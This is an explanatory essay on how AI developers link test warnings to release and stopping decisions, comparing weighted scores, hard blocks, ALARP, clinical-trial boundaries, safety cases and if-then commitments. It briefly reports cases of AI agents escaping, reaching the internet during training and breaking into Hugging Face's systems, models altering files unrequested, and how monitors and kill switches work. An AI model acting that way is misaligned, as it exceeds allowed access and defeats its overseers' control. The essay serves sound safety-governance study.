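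For example, a company wants to publish the weights of a model that has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. It first gives a few partners access to a hosted version, in which the flaw would do harm of only 2, so the expected harm of the trial is 0.1. If the trial would expose 80% of such flaws and raise no false alarms, a clean result would reduce the chance of a flaw to just over 1%, and the company should still hold back the weights. If the trial would expose 90%, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.5%, and the company could publish. If it would expose none, the chance would still be 5%.

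The flaws a trial can expose depend partly on its size. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 sessions, testers need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of encountering it. Twenty partners who each ran 50 sessions a day would need a month to run that many. After a week they would have about an even chance of encountering the flaw, and they would still have to recognise it.

Each stage should also measure something that the previous one could not. The developer should decide in advance which results would stop the next stage, or it may find a reason to continue whatever the results.

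| Stage | What to measure before going further |
|---|---|
| Internal use | How often the model takes unrequested actions in real work, and how long staff or monitors take to notice |
| Limited outside access | Whether the same problems appear with unfamiliar tasks and software, and how quickly the developer can cut off access |
| General access | How often people misuse the model or get round its safeguards, and how much damage remains after a rollback |
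| Published weights | Before publication, what the model can do after someone retrains it to remove its safeguards |

A hosted trial can't provide the last measurement because the model's safeguards stay in place and trusted partners have little reason to attack them. The developer has to retrain a copy as an attacker would and test the result.

OpenAI's limited internal use of its model for very long tasks revealed failures that customers might otherwise have been the first to discover. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control over the model.

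A stage with few users can still be dangerous. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, models in internal use at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. A flawed model could do more damage with that access than with thousands of customers who use it to draft emails. The number of users is a poor guide to $L$ when the access they give the model varies this much.

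### OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025

In the summer of 2025, a few days before OpenAI planned to launch its first open-weight model since GPT-2, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He gave no new date and mentioned no specific dangerous finding, but Gizmodo reported his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the work, also said that this model "can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

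OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), after a delay of about three weeks. If OpenAI judged that a serious flaw would do 100 times as much harm as the delay, a chance of such a flaw above 1% would have justified waiting, provided that the tests could find it and the company was willing to act on the result. This rule can explain the decision, but OpenAI did not publish such a calculation, so we can't conclude that it reasoned this way.

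OpenAI could withdraw the April update to GPT-4o within days. A similar rollback would have been impossible for the open-weight model, so equally strong unease among testers would have been a better reason to delay that model than to delay the GPT-4o update. Launching the update may still have been wrong under the rule, because a hosted model with a very large number of users can do a lot of harm in a few days.

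The open-weight model's eventual release doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile. The extra tests may have been a sensible precaution even if they found nothing. Companies can also delay releases for reasons other than caution. OpenAI had already postponed the same model in June, and Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reports that Altman's reason then was an unexpected and "quite amazing" development.

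### When harm can outrun a human decision

How quickly a harm happens is a separate question from whether it can be reversed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable". An attack may take a service offline in seconds, although engineers can restore it within an hour. Users' reliance on a model may grow slowly, yet be very hard to reverse. A review can take place while slow harm is developing, but it may start too late to limit fast harm.

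Before a launch, the model is usually waiting for people to decide. During training or use, it keeps acting while they think. Suppose a monitor raises an alert with a chance $q$ of being correct. If it is correct, the model does harm of $h$ per hour until someone stops it. A person needs $T$ hours to stop it, and a pause costs $c$. An automatic stop costs $c$ every time. A person avoids that cost when the alert is false but, when it is real, pays $c$ and lets harm of $hT$ occur first. If the automatic stop takes effect at once, it is the better choice when

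$$q > \frac{c}{c + hT}$$

Suppose a pause does 0.1 units of harm, a real problem does 2 units per hour until the model is stopped, and a person takes 2.5 hours to stop it. An automatic stop is then better whenever the alert has more than about a 2% chance of being correct. If a person can stop the model in three minutes, that threshold rises to 50%. It is also 50% if the person takes 2.5 hours but a pause does 5 units of harm. An automatic stop is therefore easiest to defend when people are slow to respond, harm builds up fast and pausing does little harm.

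In the September 2026 incident, OpenAI took about 2.5 hours to stop a training run in which the model had used its route to the internet to reach an outside chatbot. Someone was reviewing the monitoring alert within minutes, but the run "did not stop automatically as expected", according to a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone finally shut it down by hand. Most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert, so faster detection would have helped very little.

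In November, OpenAI described a system for stopping research jobs more quickly. Each job has its own ID, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission before producing more output. A person or a monitoring system can withdraw the permission. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains, the research program may keep running, but it can't get more output from the model through that system. The method therefore doesn't depend on the program obeying a shutdown order.

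The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took that long, a faster switch would hardly shorten the hour-long response. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's system now stops the work automatically and calls in security staff if monitoring detects a model in training reaching the internet. An automatic stop makes sense here because OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and the pause affects only the job concerned.

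Other alerts need more checking first. According to Diario TI, OpenAI begins with simple detectors that examine a model's internal activity and are set to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. More expensive systems then review what the detectors flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't. An automatic stop triggered by the first detectors alone would interrupt a lot of harmless work. The later checks reduce that problem but take time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

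OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors. Business Today reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. With that much warning, even a slow human decision could have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, already knowing what had happened, and Diario TI found no published independent validation.

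All of these alert and stopping times come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent results for its stopping system, or figures for how often the system stops jobs and how many of those stops follow false alarms. Without the false-alarm figure, outsiders can't estimate $q$ or tell whether the system interrupts too much work.

The harm from a false stop also depends on where the model is running. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's system refuses all requests from research jobs if the system itself fails. For research, that may waste some hours and leave computers idle. If a hospital relied on a model to sort emergency calls, the same design could do harm every time the stopping system failed. The hospital would need another way to sort calls before it could safely let the model stop automatically.

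## Rules that link warnings to consequences

A company can decide in advance what each kind of warning will lead to, instead of repeating these calculations for every warning. Four days before a launch, it has little time and strongly wants to hear that all is well. Engineers, doctors and regulators have designed many such rules. Some specify which decision follows from a given score, while others require a response when someone objects. There is a separate dispute about how free people should be to depart from these rules.

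### Weighted scores

The simplest rule takes a weighted average of the test scores and allows the release if it reaches a cut-off. Suppose the model in the opening situation scores 95 out of 100 for coding, 92 for refusing dangerous requests, 90 in the user trial and 30 for its conduct on long tasks. With equal weights the average is about 77, so a cut-off of 75 would allow the release despite the altered files. If conduct counted for 40% and the other scores for 20% each, the average would be about 67 and the company would hold the model.

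The result of a weighted index depends on weights that somebody has to choose. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) compared two models that drafted credit memos for a bank. With equal weights, Llama 4 scored 2.59 and Gemini 2.5 scored 2.45. The paper reports that the order reversed, with Llama at 2.37 and Gemini at 2.62, when accurate citations and a low rate of unsupported statements counted for more. However, the printed weights for the second comparison add up to 1.15, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives both models about 2.40. The paper uses the index only to rank systems that have already met a minimum on every important metric.

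A geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product, makes it harder for good scores to compensate for a bad one. The model with the altered files would score 70 instead of 77, which is still a small penalty. The geometric mean falls far below the ordinary average only when a score is close to zero. If the conduct score were 3, the ordinary average would be 70 and the geometric mean 39.

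### Hard blocks

A hard block stops a release because of one listed finding, whatever the other scores. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) combines such blocks with a geometric mean in an index for AI agents that use tools and take actions. The index scores four components from 0 to 100: behaviour in tests, the quality of the agent's instructions and working context, evidence of compliance with rules, and the organisation's arrangements for overseeing the agent.

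An agent needs 65 for the rating "ready with caveats" and 85 for "ready". If a hard block applies, the final score cannot exceed 64:

$$\text{final score} = \min(\text{combined score},\ 64)$$

The list of blocks includes prohibited uses, critical safety failures, breaches of tool rules and missing mandatory compliance evidence. If the company put unrequested file changes on such a list, the testers' report would stop the launch however well the model wrote code. The developers would still see the uncapped score, which shows whether a blocked agent is improving. The index also blocks the release when a whole component lacks enough evidence, until someone supplies it.

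Bousetouane tested the index on twelve configurations: three models, each with a poor and a good working context, in healthcare and in finance. The index was calculated from 25 test turns, and ten different turns served as an exam, which eight configurations failed. The index almost always ranked configurations that failed below those that passed, with a value of 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

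The evidence for the hard blocks themselves is much weaker. They applied to six configurations, all of which already scored below 57, so the cap changed nothing. Two other configurations failed the exam although the index rated them "ready with caveats". One scored only 52 for behaviour but 92 or 93 on everything else, and its geometric mean was 80. In Bousetouane's table, every failure scored about 52 or less for behaviour and every pass scored at least 96, so the behaviour score alone would have separated the groups perfectly. The paper nevertheless gives behaviour alone a value of 0.80. A minimum of 60 for behaviour would have caught both missed failures, but it is easy to choose a good minimum after seeing the results. Bousetouane also works for the company behind the index.

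Each additional check that can block a release brings more false alarms. If every check fails 5% of sound models and the checks err independently, six checks will stop 26% of sound models and twenty will stop 64%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their design and suggest applying minimums only to metrics that correspond to a material harm.

A company also has to decide what ends a block. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a procedure that can pass a model, block it or limit its use. If harmful language increases after training, for example, the system blocks the new version and returns to the last approved one. The safety lead must then approve the fix and the repeat tests. Catapang admits that companies could set lenient limits to avoid blocks, and asks for written reasons for the limits and an independent review of them. The paper includes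 a plan for measuring false alarms and misses but no results.

### Observe, review or block

*AGO AI Quality Gate* lets users set each metric to observe, review or block. Unlike a list of hard blocks, it also has an outcome for missing results and a way to allow for chance. It gives each test case one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. One blocked case blocks the whole version. If no case could be evaluated, the version is not evaluable. Otherwise, if no case is blocked but at least one needs review or lacks evidence, the version goes to a person. A version can be promoted without manual review only if every case passes.

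Missing evidence can therefore never produce a pass, and neither can an invalid score from an automated grader (a language model that scores another system's answers). If the grader returns a 7 on a scale from 0 to 1, AGO records a failed metric and sends the case to a person. It doesn't convert the 7 to a 1, because a broken grader could then produce a confident approval.

Before the grader's scores may influence decisions in a new field, its users must compare them with human labels on at least 30 cases for a rough check, or 100 for real decisions. Two people label the cases independently, and the set must contain a reasonable share of both good and bad answers. Metrics that depend on the grader normally start in review mode. They may block only after the comparison shows that the grader is accurate enough, without too much uncertainty. Changing the grader model cancels this approval.

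The paper tested two graders on 1,200 answers from 12 public datasets. GPT-4o would rate a properly supported answer above an unsupported one about 78% of the time. The cheaper GPT-4.1 nano would do so 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The cheaper grader's output didn't reveal this weakness, because it returned valid scores and plausible explanations throughout. GPT-4o's results ranged from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best dataset. These figures measure agreement with reference labels from language models that the dataset's creators had calibrated against human judgements.

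To compare a new version with the old one, AGO estimates the chance that the new version is worse by more than a set margin:

$$\rho = P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}} - 0.03 \mid \text{data})$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the true pass rates, which the tests can only estimate. By default, the rule sends the version to review if $\rho$ is at least 0.5 and blocks it if $\rho$ is at least 0.8.

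Suppose the old version passed 90 of 100 cases. Its true pass rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 94%. If the new version passes 85 of 100, the probability $\rho$ that the true pass rate fell by more than three points is about 0.66, and the version goes to review. If it passes only 80, $\rho$ is about 0.91 and the rule blocks it. With 1,000 cases for each version, a fall from 900 passes to 850 also gives a $\rho$ of about 0.91, so in this larger test the rule blocks a five-point fall too.

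The three-point margin suits common, moderate faults better than rare, serious ones. Suppose the predecessor of the model in the opening situation altered files in none of 200 sessions, and the new model altered them in six of 200. Then $\rho$ is about 0.46, and this comparison on its own would let the new model through. With a one-point margin, $\rho$ would be about 0.94 and the rule would block the model. AGO lets users change the margin, and for some failures they can avoid choosing one, because a blocking finding always overrides the statistical comparison.

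The paper tested the statistical rule on simulated versions whose true pass rates had fallen by five points, with 20 to 200 cases per version. It compared this rule with a naive one that releases a version unless its observed pass rate has fallen by more than three points.

| Rule | Worse versions released | Unchanged versions sent to review or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | 29.3–41.8% | 17.9–43.7% |
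| AGO default, review at 0.5 | 29.8–43.9% | 17.0–39.4% |
| AGO strict setting, review at 0.4 | 22.2–35.1% | 23.8–48.6% |

The default setting protected users no better than the naive rule. The strict setting did better at every test size but still released more than a fifth of the worse versions, and it held up more versions that hadn't changed. These figures cover only the statistical rule. In the full procedure, a failed case that calls for review would send the version to a person anyway, and nobody simulated how well that person would decide. Employees of the company that runs AGO wrote the paper, which doesn't report whether AGO has prevented bad releases in practice.

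### Two limits, with a duty to reduce risk between them

British safety regulation sets requirements according to estimated risk. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above an upper limit, and it needs no further justification if its risk is below a lower one. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For the yearly risk that a nuclear plant kills a member of the public, Koessler and colleagues cite a British upper limit of one in 10,000 and a lower limit of one in a million.

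In the middle region, the operator must adopt a further precaution unless its cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the key case on what is reasonably practicable concerned the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

The word "grossly" makes the rule stricter than a plain comparison of costs and benefits. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for such comparisons. A precaution that would prevent 0.01 deaths on average is then worth £10,000, so a plain comparison would require it only if it cost less. ALARP could still require it at £15,000, but almost certainly not at £1 million. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the principle vague and say it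 encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

An AI company could apply the same structure to its estimate of the chance that a model has a serious flaw. Suppose it forbids the release of a hosted model when that chance is above 20% and requires no further precautions when it is below 1%. In the earlier worked example, the chance starts at 5%, between the two limits. A warning raises it to 30%, so the company cannot release the model until it has reduced the risk. A pass lowers it to 1.2%, so the company must still take reasonable precautions, such as restricting the folders the model can edit.

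These limits are only as useful as the estimate. When a developer could check its test against only five known failures, the chance of a flaw after a warning was between 13% and 34%, a range that includes the 20% limit. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They would therefore let risk thresholds inform a decision but not determine it.

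HSE demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible. Under this approach, a missing test result would be a reason for more safeguards, even though it does not change the estimate of the flaw. Under the strictest reading of the upper limit, a risk above it is unacceptable whatever the benefits. But guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019) allows an activity in the unacceptable region to continue for "exceptional reasons", so even a rule that appears to forbid something may allow exceptions. HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

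*EnterpriseVal* has a similar design for AI systems, but it sets two standards for each metric instead of two limits on overall risk. A system that misses the lower standard on any metric is rejected, and one that meets the higher standard on every metric can go into wide use. If a system falls between the two, the business may use it with extra checks or a narrower scope, but must set a date for meeting the higher standard. The business agrees on the standards before anyone sees the results.

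In the bank's pilot, Gemini 2.5 found 80% of the relevant policy requirements. Approval for wide use required more than 80%, so the model got only conditional approval on that metric. The pilot had not recorded how many items people had graded, so nobody could tell whether the shortfall was real. Ali and colleagues recommend grading more items before reaching a verdict, and they calculate that about 196 would be enough to distinguish limits five points apart when the true rate is near 85%. Writing down the limits also revealed that the bank had mistakenly recorded a looser limit on irrelevant content for wide use than for the minimum standard.

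### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Researchers running medical trials often check the results partway through so that they can stop early if a treatment is clearly harmful or clearly better. Each extra check makes a striking difference more likely to appear by chance. If a treatment has no effect and researchers apply the usual 5% test both halfway and at the end, they will wrongly find an effect about 8% of the time.

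A *stopping boundary* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early look. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* uses a common method, O'Brien-Fleming, which sets the boundary at P = 0.0031 halfway through the trial. If the treatment had no effect, a difference large enough to cross this boundary would occur 0.31% of the time. The boundary at the end is P = 0.0497, and the overall rate of false findings stays at 5%.

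When a clinical trial's interim results cross a statistical boundary, this often leads to advice rather than an automatic stop. An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and a separate steering committee usually decides. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, recommends that researchers explain their stopping guidelines and name who will make the final decision. In *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, the steering committee may reject a recommendation to stop for lack of benefit. The trial can also stop for safety even if its results cross no statistical boundary.

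Committees have this freedom because a boundary doesn't include everything relevant to the decision. In *The EPICS Trial*, which studied child survival in Guinea-Bissau, the committee uses a boundary to help it decide but also considers the balance of risks and benefits and evidence from elsewhere. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* goes further, stating that the necessary standard of proof "cannot be specified precisely". Its committee works on the principle that a difference of at least three standard errors (a measure of the uncertainty in a result) may be needed to stop or change the trial. The committee can ask for further analyses if the data don't settle a question.

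Some clinical trials combine fixed stopping rules with advice. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a cancer trial that ends after its first interim analysis if fewer than half of the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the control group. For other results, the monitoring committee advises the steering committee, which makes the decision but must tell the ethics committee if it doesn't follow the advice. An AI company could copy this by letting executives override a warning only if they report the override to someone outside the launch team.

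Repeatedly testing an AI model can cause errors in either direction. If a company halts a model as soon as any weekly test raises an alarm, it will halt more and more sound models as the weeks go by. If it instead repeats a failed test until the model passes, it will release more flawed ones. If a test catches 80% of flawed models, an unchanged flawed model has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent runs. The company should fix the number of runs beforehand and judge all the results together.

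Requiring a second warning reduces false alarms but misses more flawed models. In *Effect of intermediate care on mortality following emergency abdominal surgery*, a significant difference at the first interim analysis leads to a second analysis with more patients, and the committee can advise stopping the trial only if that is also significant. If an AI company required two independent warnings from tests with the error rates in the earlier worked example, false alarms would fall from 10% to 1%, but the company would miss 36% of flawed models instead of 20%. That trade-off might be reasonable for a hosted model that can be rolled back quickly, but it would be a poor one for published weights.

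### Safety cases

A *safety case* requires its author to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A warning is then an objection to that argument. Specialists call such an objection a *defeater* because it would defeat part of the argument if it were correct.

In the opening situation, the company might claim that its hosted model will not seriously damage customers' files. It could support this with three claims: the model rarely edits files outside its task, the surrounding software limits which folders it can reach, and customers can restore anything it damages. The testers' report is evidence against the first claim. The company can answer by showing that a bug in the test software caused all six incidents. It can also concede that the first claim is false and rely on the other two, but then it needs good evidence for them. If some customers have no backups,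 the claim about restoring files is false too, and the argument depends only on the folder limits.

If the company cannot answer the objection, it has to hold the release, add a safeguard or make a narrower claim. It might release the model without access to files, for example, and keep working on the problem. The testers can raise the objection without knowing the error rate of their test, so this design works well for unexplained behaviour and expert unease.

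*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how to track objections in a table, which lists each objection's severity, the claim it challenges and whether the authors have resolved it. One claim in the example is that AI agents under oversight can't cause harm unless they are as good at concealment as the best humans. The objection is that an agent could act faster than its overseers can respond, without hiding anything. The table lists this objection as high in severity and unresolved.

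How much an objection matters depends on the rest of the argument. According to the paper, many of its objections would be fatal if the case relied only on the model's inability to do harm, but they matter less because the case also relies on safeguards that would limit the harm. This is reasonable only if the safeguards don't share the same weakness. An agent that acts fast, for instance, could defeat both a human overseer and a monitoring system that waits for a person to approve a stop.

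An unresolved objection in this table shows where the case needs more evidence or argument. A company that uses the table for release decisions still has to specify which objections block a release and who judges the answers. Without such a rule, a developer could list a serious objection, call it "acknowledged" and release the model anyway. A written answer can also sound convincing and be wrong, so the reviewer should be someone who did not write the argument and can see the evidence behind it.

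*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises existing approaches to safety cases for AI alignment and argues that developers should learn from industries that have used safety cases for longer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have begun to use safety cases for particular risks, and some researchers want safety cases to be a key input to release decisions. But there is little guidance on how to incorporate the results of risk analysis, and it is unclear whether the method suits a technology that changes so quickly. A safety case written for one version of a model may fail when the next version gains a new ability, and the developer then has to check every claim that assumed the model lacked it.

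### The designs compared

The table shows how each design would normally treat a warning. The entries for who can lift the consequence are partly recommendations, because several designs do not specify this.

| Signal | Default consequence | Who can lift it | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low total on a weighted score | No release below the cut-off | Whoever has authority over the weights and cut-off | Needs its own rule, since leaving out a bad score raises the average |
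| Finding on a hard-block list | No release | A named reviewer, after a fix and a new test | Blocks release if the evidence is mandatory |
| Failed metric or probable decline in AGO | Record, review or block, depending on the metric and the size of the decline | A human reviewer | Review or "not evaluable", never a pass |
| Risk estimate under ALARP | Forbidden above the upper limit, further precautions between the limits | The body that accepts the justification, with exceptions above the limit only for stated reasons | Stricter precautions as uncertainty grows |
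| Interim result that crosses a trial boundary | Usually a recommendation to stop | The steering committee | The monitoring committee can ask for more data or analysis |
| Objection to a safety case | Release waits for an answer | An independent reviewer who accepts the answer | The claim lacks support until evidence arrives |

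## Automatic triggers or judgement: the arguments and the experiments

Every design in the table lets somebody waive the consequence of a warning, and researchers disagree about how much discretion that person should have. Some want companies to commit to a response before they see a result, so that nobody can talk them into a launch after a bad one. Others think AI risk is too hard to measure for strict rules and want thresholds to guide the people who decide. Both sides make assumptions about how people respond to warnings, and experiments in hospitals and in psychology have tested some of these assumptions.

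### Commitments made in advance

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay release or development until those protections are ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, works through an example in which the dangerous ability, or *tripwire*, is giving advice good enough that a malicious person without expertise would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months.

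If a model can give such advice, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't release the model or even keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development when tests suggest that a model is close to the tripwire, because the developer is already storing the model by the time it has the ability.

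Researchers can't test this tripwire directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon. They can give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but such studies are slow and expensive. They can also have human experts play the part of a future model, see where novices most need help, and build quick tests from the transcripts. In 2024 most developers used simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is easier than guiding someone through a weapons project, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be unable to give dangerous help. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the commitment applies once tests show a model is fairly near the tripwire. This reduces misses but, by design, produces some false alarms.

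One argument for deciding in advance is that it limits rationalisation. Koessler and colleagues, who don't want risk thresholds to settle decisions, still argue that once a company has a risk estimate, it has strong incentives to claim that the risk is acceptable. In the opening situation, the company could easily persuade itself that altering files in 3% of sessions is tolerable. Writing down 3% as a tolerable rate would have been harder six months earlier, when no launch depended on it.

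Outsiders can also check a specific promise more easily than a general one. If a company has published a tripwire and the protections that go with it, an auditor can check whether the model reached the tripwire and whether the protections were in place. A promise only to weigh all relevant factors leaves the auditor little to compare the company's conduct with. Karnofsky expects commitments to succeed in the long run only if qualified outside auditors emerge and regulation backs the promises.

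Karnofsky discusses preparation at greater length than any other benefit of commitments. Test designers learn from a commitment what to look for, and security teams learn what they need to build and by when. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. People who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive can also accept the same commitment, because those who expect them soon get protections soon, while those who think they may never arrive can expect to do little beyond testing.

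Karnofsky concedes that the commitments are imprecise. The example doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, and there was no settled way to decide whether protections were sufficient. In 2024 Google DeepMind's framework named dangerous levels of ability but left protections to be chosen case by case. Karnofsky describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and expects that many of the tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also accepts that no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability.

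He also thinks that if-then commitments suit a small number of large disasters better than harm that builds up over many minor incidents. Companies may do better to handle gradual harm by noticing problems and responding to them. The altered files may be an example of gradual harm, if the habit makes many customers lose an occasional file but never causes one large loss.

By mid-2025, some models were close to the limits companies had set. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, responded that plans for models near an intolerable risk must include refusing to release them. They objected mainly that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what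 to do. They want thresholds to have a margin of safety, and they want governments, academics and civil society to help set them now, whereas Karnofsky had expected regulators to take over after a few years of voluntary experiments.

### Thresholds that inform a decision

A threshold *determines* a decision if crossing it settles that decision, and *informs* it if crossing it is one consideration among several. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds only to inform decisions as long as risk estimates remain unreliable. They point out that there is no accident record and that the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about malicious groups and society's weak points.

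Suppose a company sets a threshold of 1% for the added risk of catastrophe, and its experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 3%. Under a strict rule, the release would depend on which experts the company asked. If the threshold only informs the decision, the company can treat the spread as a sign that it needs better evidence and look for some before deciding.

Koessler and colleagues suggest several consequences less strict than a ban. These consequences differ most in what happens if whoever receives the warning does nothing.

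| Consequence of crossing the threshold | If nobody responds |
|---|---|
| The company notifies its board or a regulator | The launch goes ahead |
| The board or regulator may veto the launch | The launch goes ahead |
| The board or regulator must give permission | The launch waits |
| The company must run deeper tests, perhaps with outside evaluators | The launch waits for the results |

Four days before launch, the outcome could depend on whether the regulator has a veto or the company needs its permission. A regulator with a veto that needs ten days to read the testers' report would lose its chance to object, unless the rule also included a waiting period. If the company needed permission, those ten days would delay the launch. Deeper tests would also allow more time, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the results will mean, or the company will face the same argument a week later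 with more data.

Koessler and colleagues are more willing to rely on capability thresholds, which they describe as a key trigger for stronger safety measures, including fast responses such as a pause. But they add that these thresholds, too, may only inform decisions. Their disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore fairly narrow. Both would watch for the same abilities, but Karnofsky would require the company to act when a model has them, while Koessler and colleagues would allow exceptions.

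That room for judgement is the weak point of their proposal. They expect a company to weigh its own business risks and whether a rival will soon release a similar model. These concerns are realistic, but a company could use them to justify almost any launch. Requiring a regulator's permission would help, because the regulator has less to gain from the release.

The Frontier Model Forum's position is close to that of Koessler and colleagues. It treats thresholds as signs that a model needs deeper inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards, and warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without thresholds. The Forum is an industry body representing companies that would have to obey a stricter rule, so its preference for flexibility is unsurprising.

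The priority alerts in OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines combine automatic triggers with judgement, since only the pause is automatic. A company can make such a pause strict without predicting every reason it might later have to continue.

### Objections and replies

A fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce a score within it. Suppose a company must withhold any model that scores 50 or more on a test of hacking skill. Its new model scores 52 on average, but results vary between testing set-ups with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single set-up will give a score below 50 about 31% of the time. If the company tries five independent set-ups and reports the lowest score, the chance of getting under the limit rises to 84%.

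The company should choose the set-ups in advance, as with repeated runs of one test. If it then counts the highest of the five scores, the model will score below the limit only 0.3% of the time. But the company should expect more false alarms, since a weaker model that scores 45 on average would cross the limit 43% of the time, compared with 11% for a single test. Counting the highest score is still the better rule for a severe danger, and it fits Karnofsky's advice that skilled testers should try hard to get the best performance out of a model.

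Risk estimates are easier to manipulate than test scores because they involve more guesswork. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check them, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask each to estimate only one step towards the harm. For a biological attack, one assessor might consider how hard it is to obtain the material and another how hard it is to release it. Dividing the work this way makes it harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate.

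Dropping the limit doesn't end the gaming, because a launch team can still choose which evidence to present. Relying on judgement also means that a determined executive can find a reason to proceed every time. A record of overrides can reveal this. In the earlier worked example, a warning was correct about 30% of the time. Ten independent warnings of that quality would all be false alarms only about 3% of the time. A company that has overridden ten out of ten should suspect that it is overriding warnings out of habit, unless the possible harm was small in each case.

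Thresholds also go out of date. A model may pass an old test by memorising answers, or a new danger may appear that no threshold covers. Companies therefore have to revise their rules, but it is hard to tell a needed revision from an excuse to launch. A simple safeguard is to apply changes that loosen a rule only to later models. The company could then correct a bad threshold without approving the model that exposed the problem. If the threshold is absurd, the company would need an exception for the current model, and someone outside the launch team should have to approve it.

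Pressure from rivals is harder to answer. A company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public may face much the same danger either way. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that allows a commitment to lapse if a developer that doesn't follow it is close to building more capable models. Outsiders could then ask which rival the company means and what evidence it has, though "close" is a matter of judgement. He also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but it weakened that promise in 2026.

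Judgement is at least as vulnerable to competitive pressure as automatic triggers are. Suppose five companies have similar models, and each reasons that its own release adds little danger because the other four will release theirs. All five then release, and the public faces the full risk even though each company thinks it contributed little. Koessler and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what baseline added risk should be measured against. If each company includes its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

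The remaining objection is that false alarms lead people to resent a rule and get round it. There is some direct evidence on this from hospitals, which have issued computerised warnings for years.

### A drug alert that was almost a hard stop

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that warns them about dangerous combinations. Most of these warnings are advisory, and doctors ignore most of them. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial in which University of Pennsylvania researchers tested a much stronger alert in 2006. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin.

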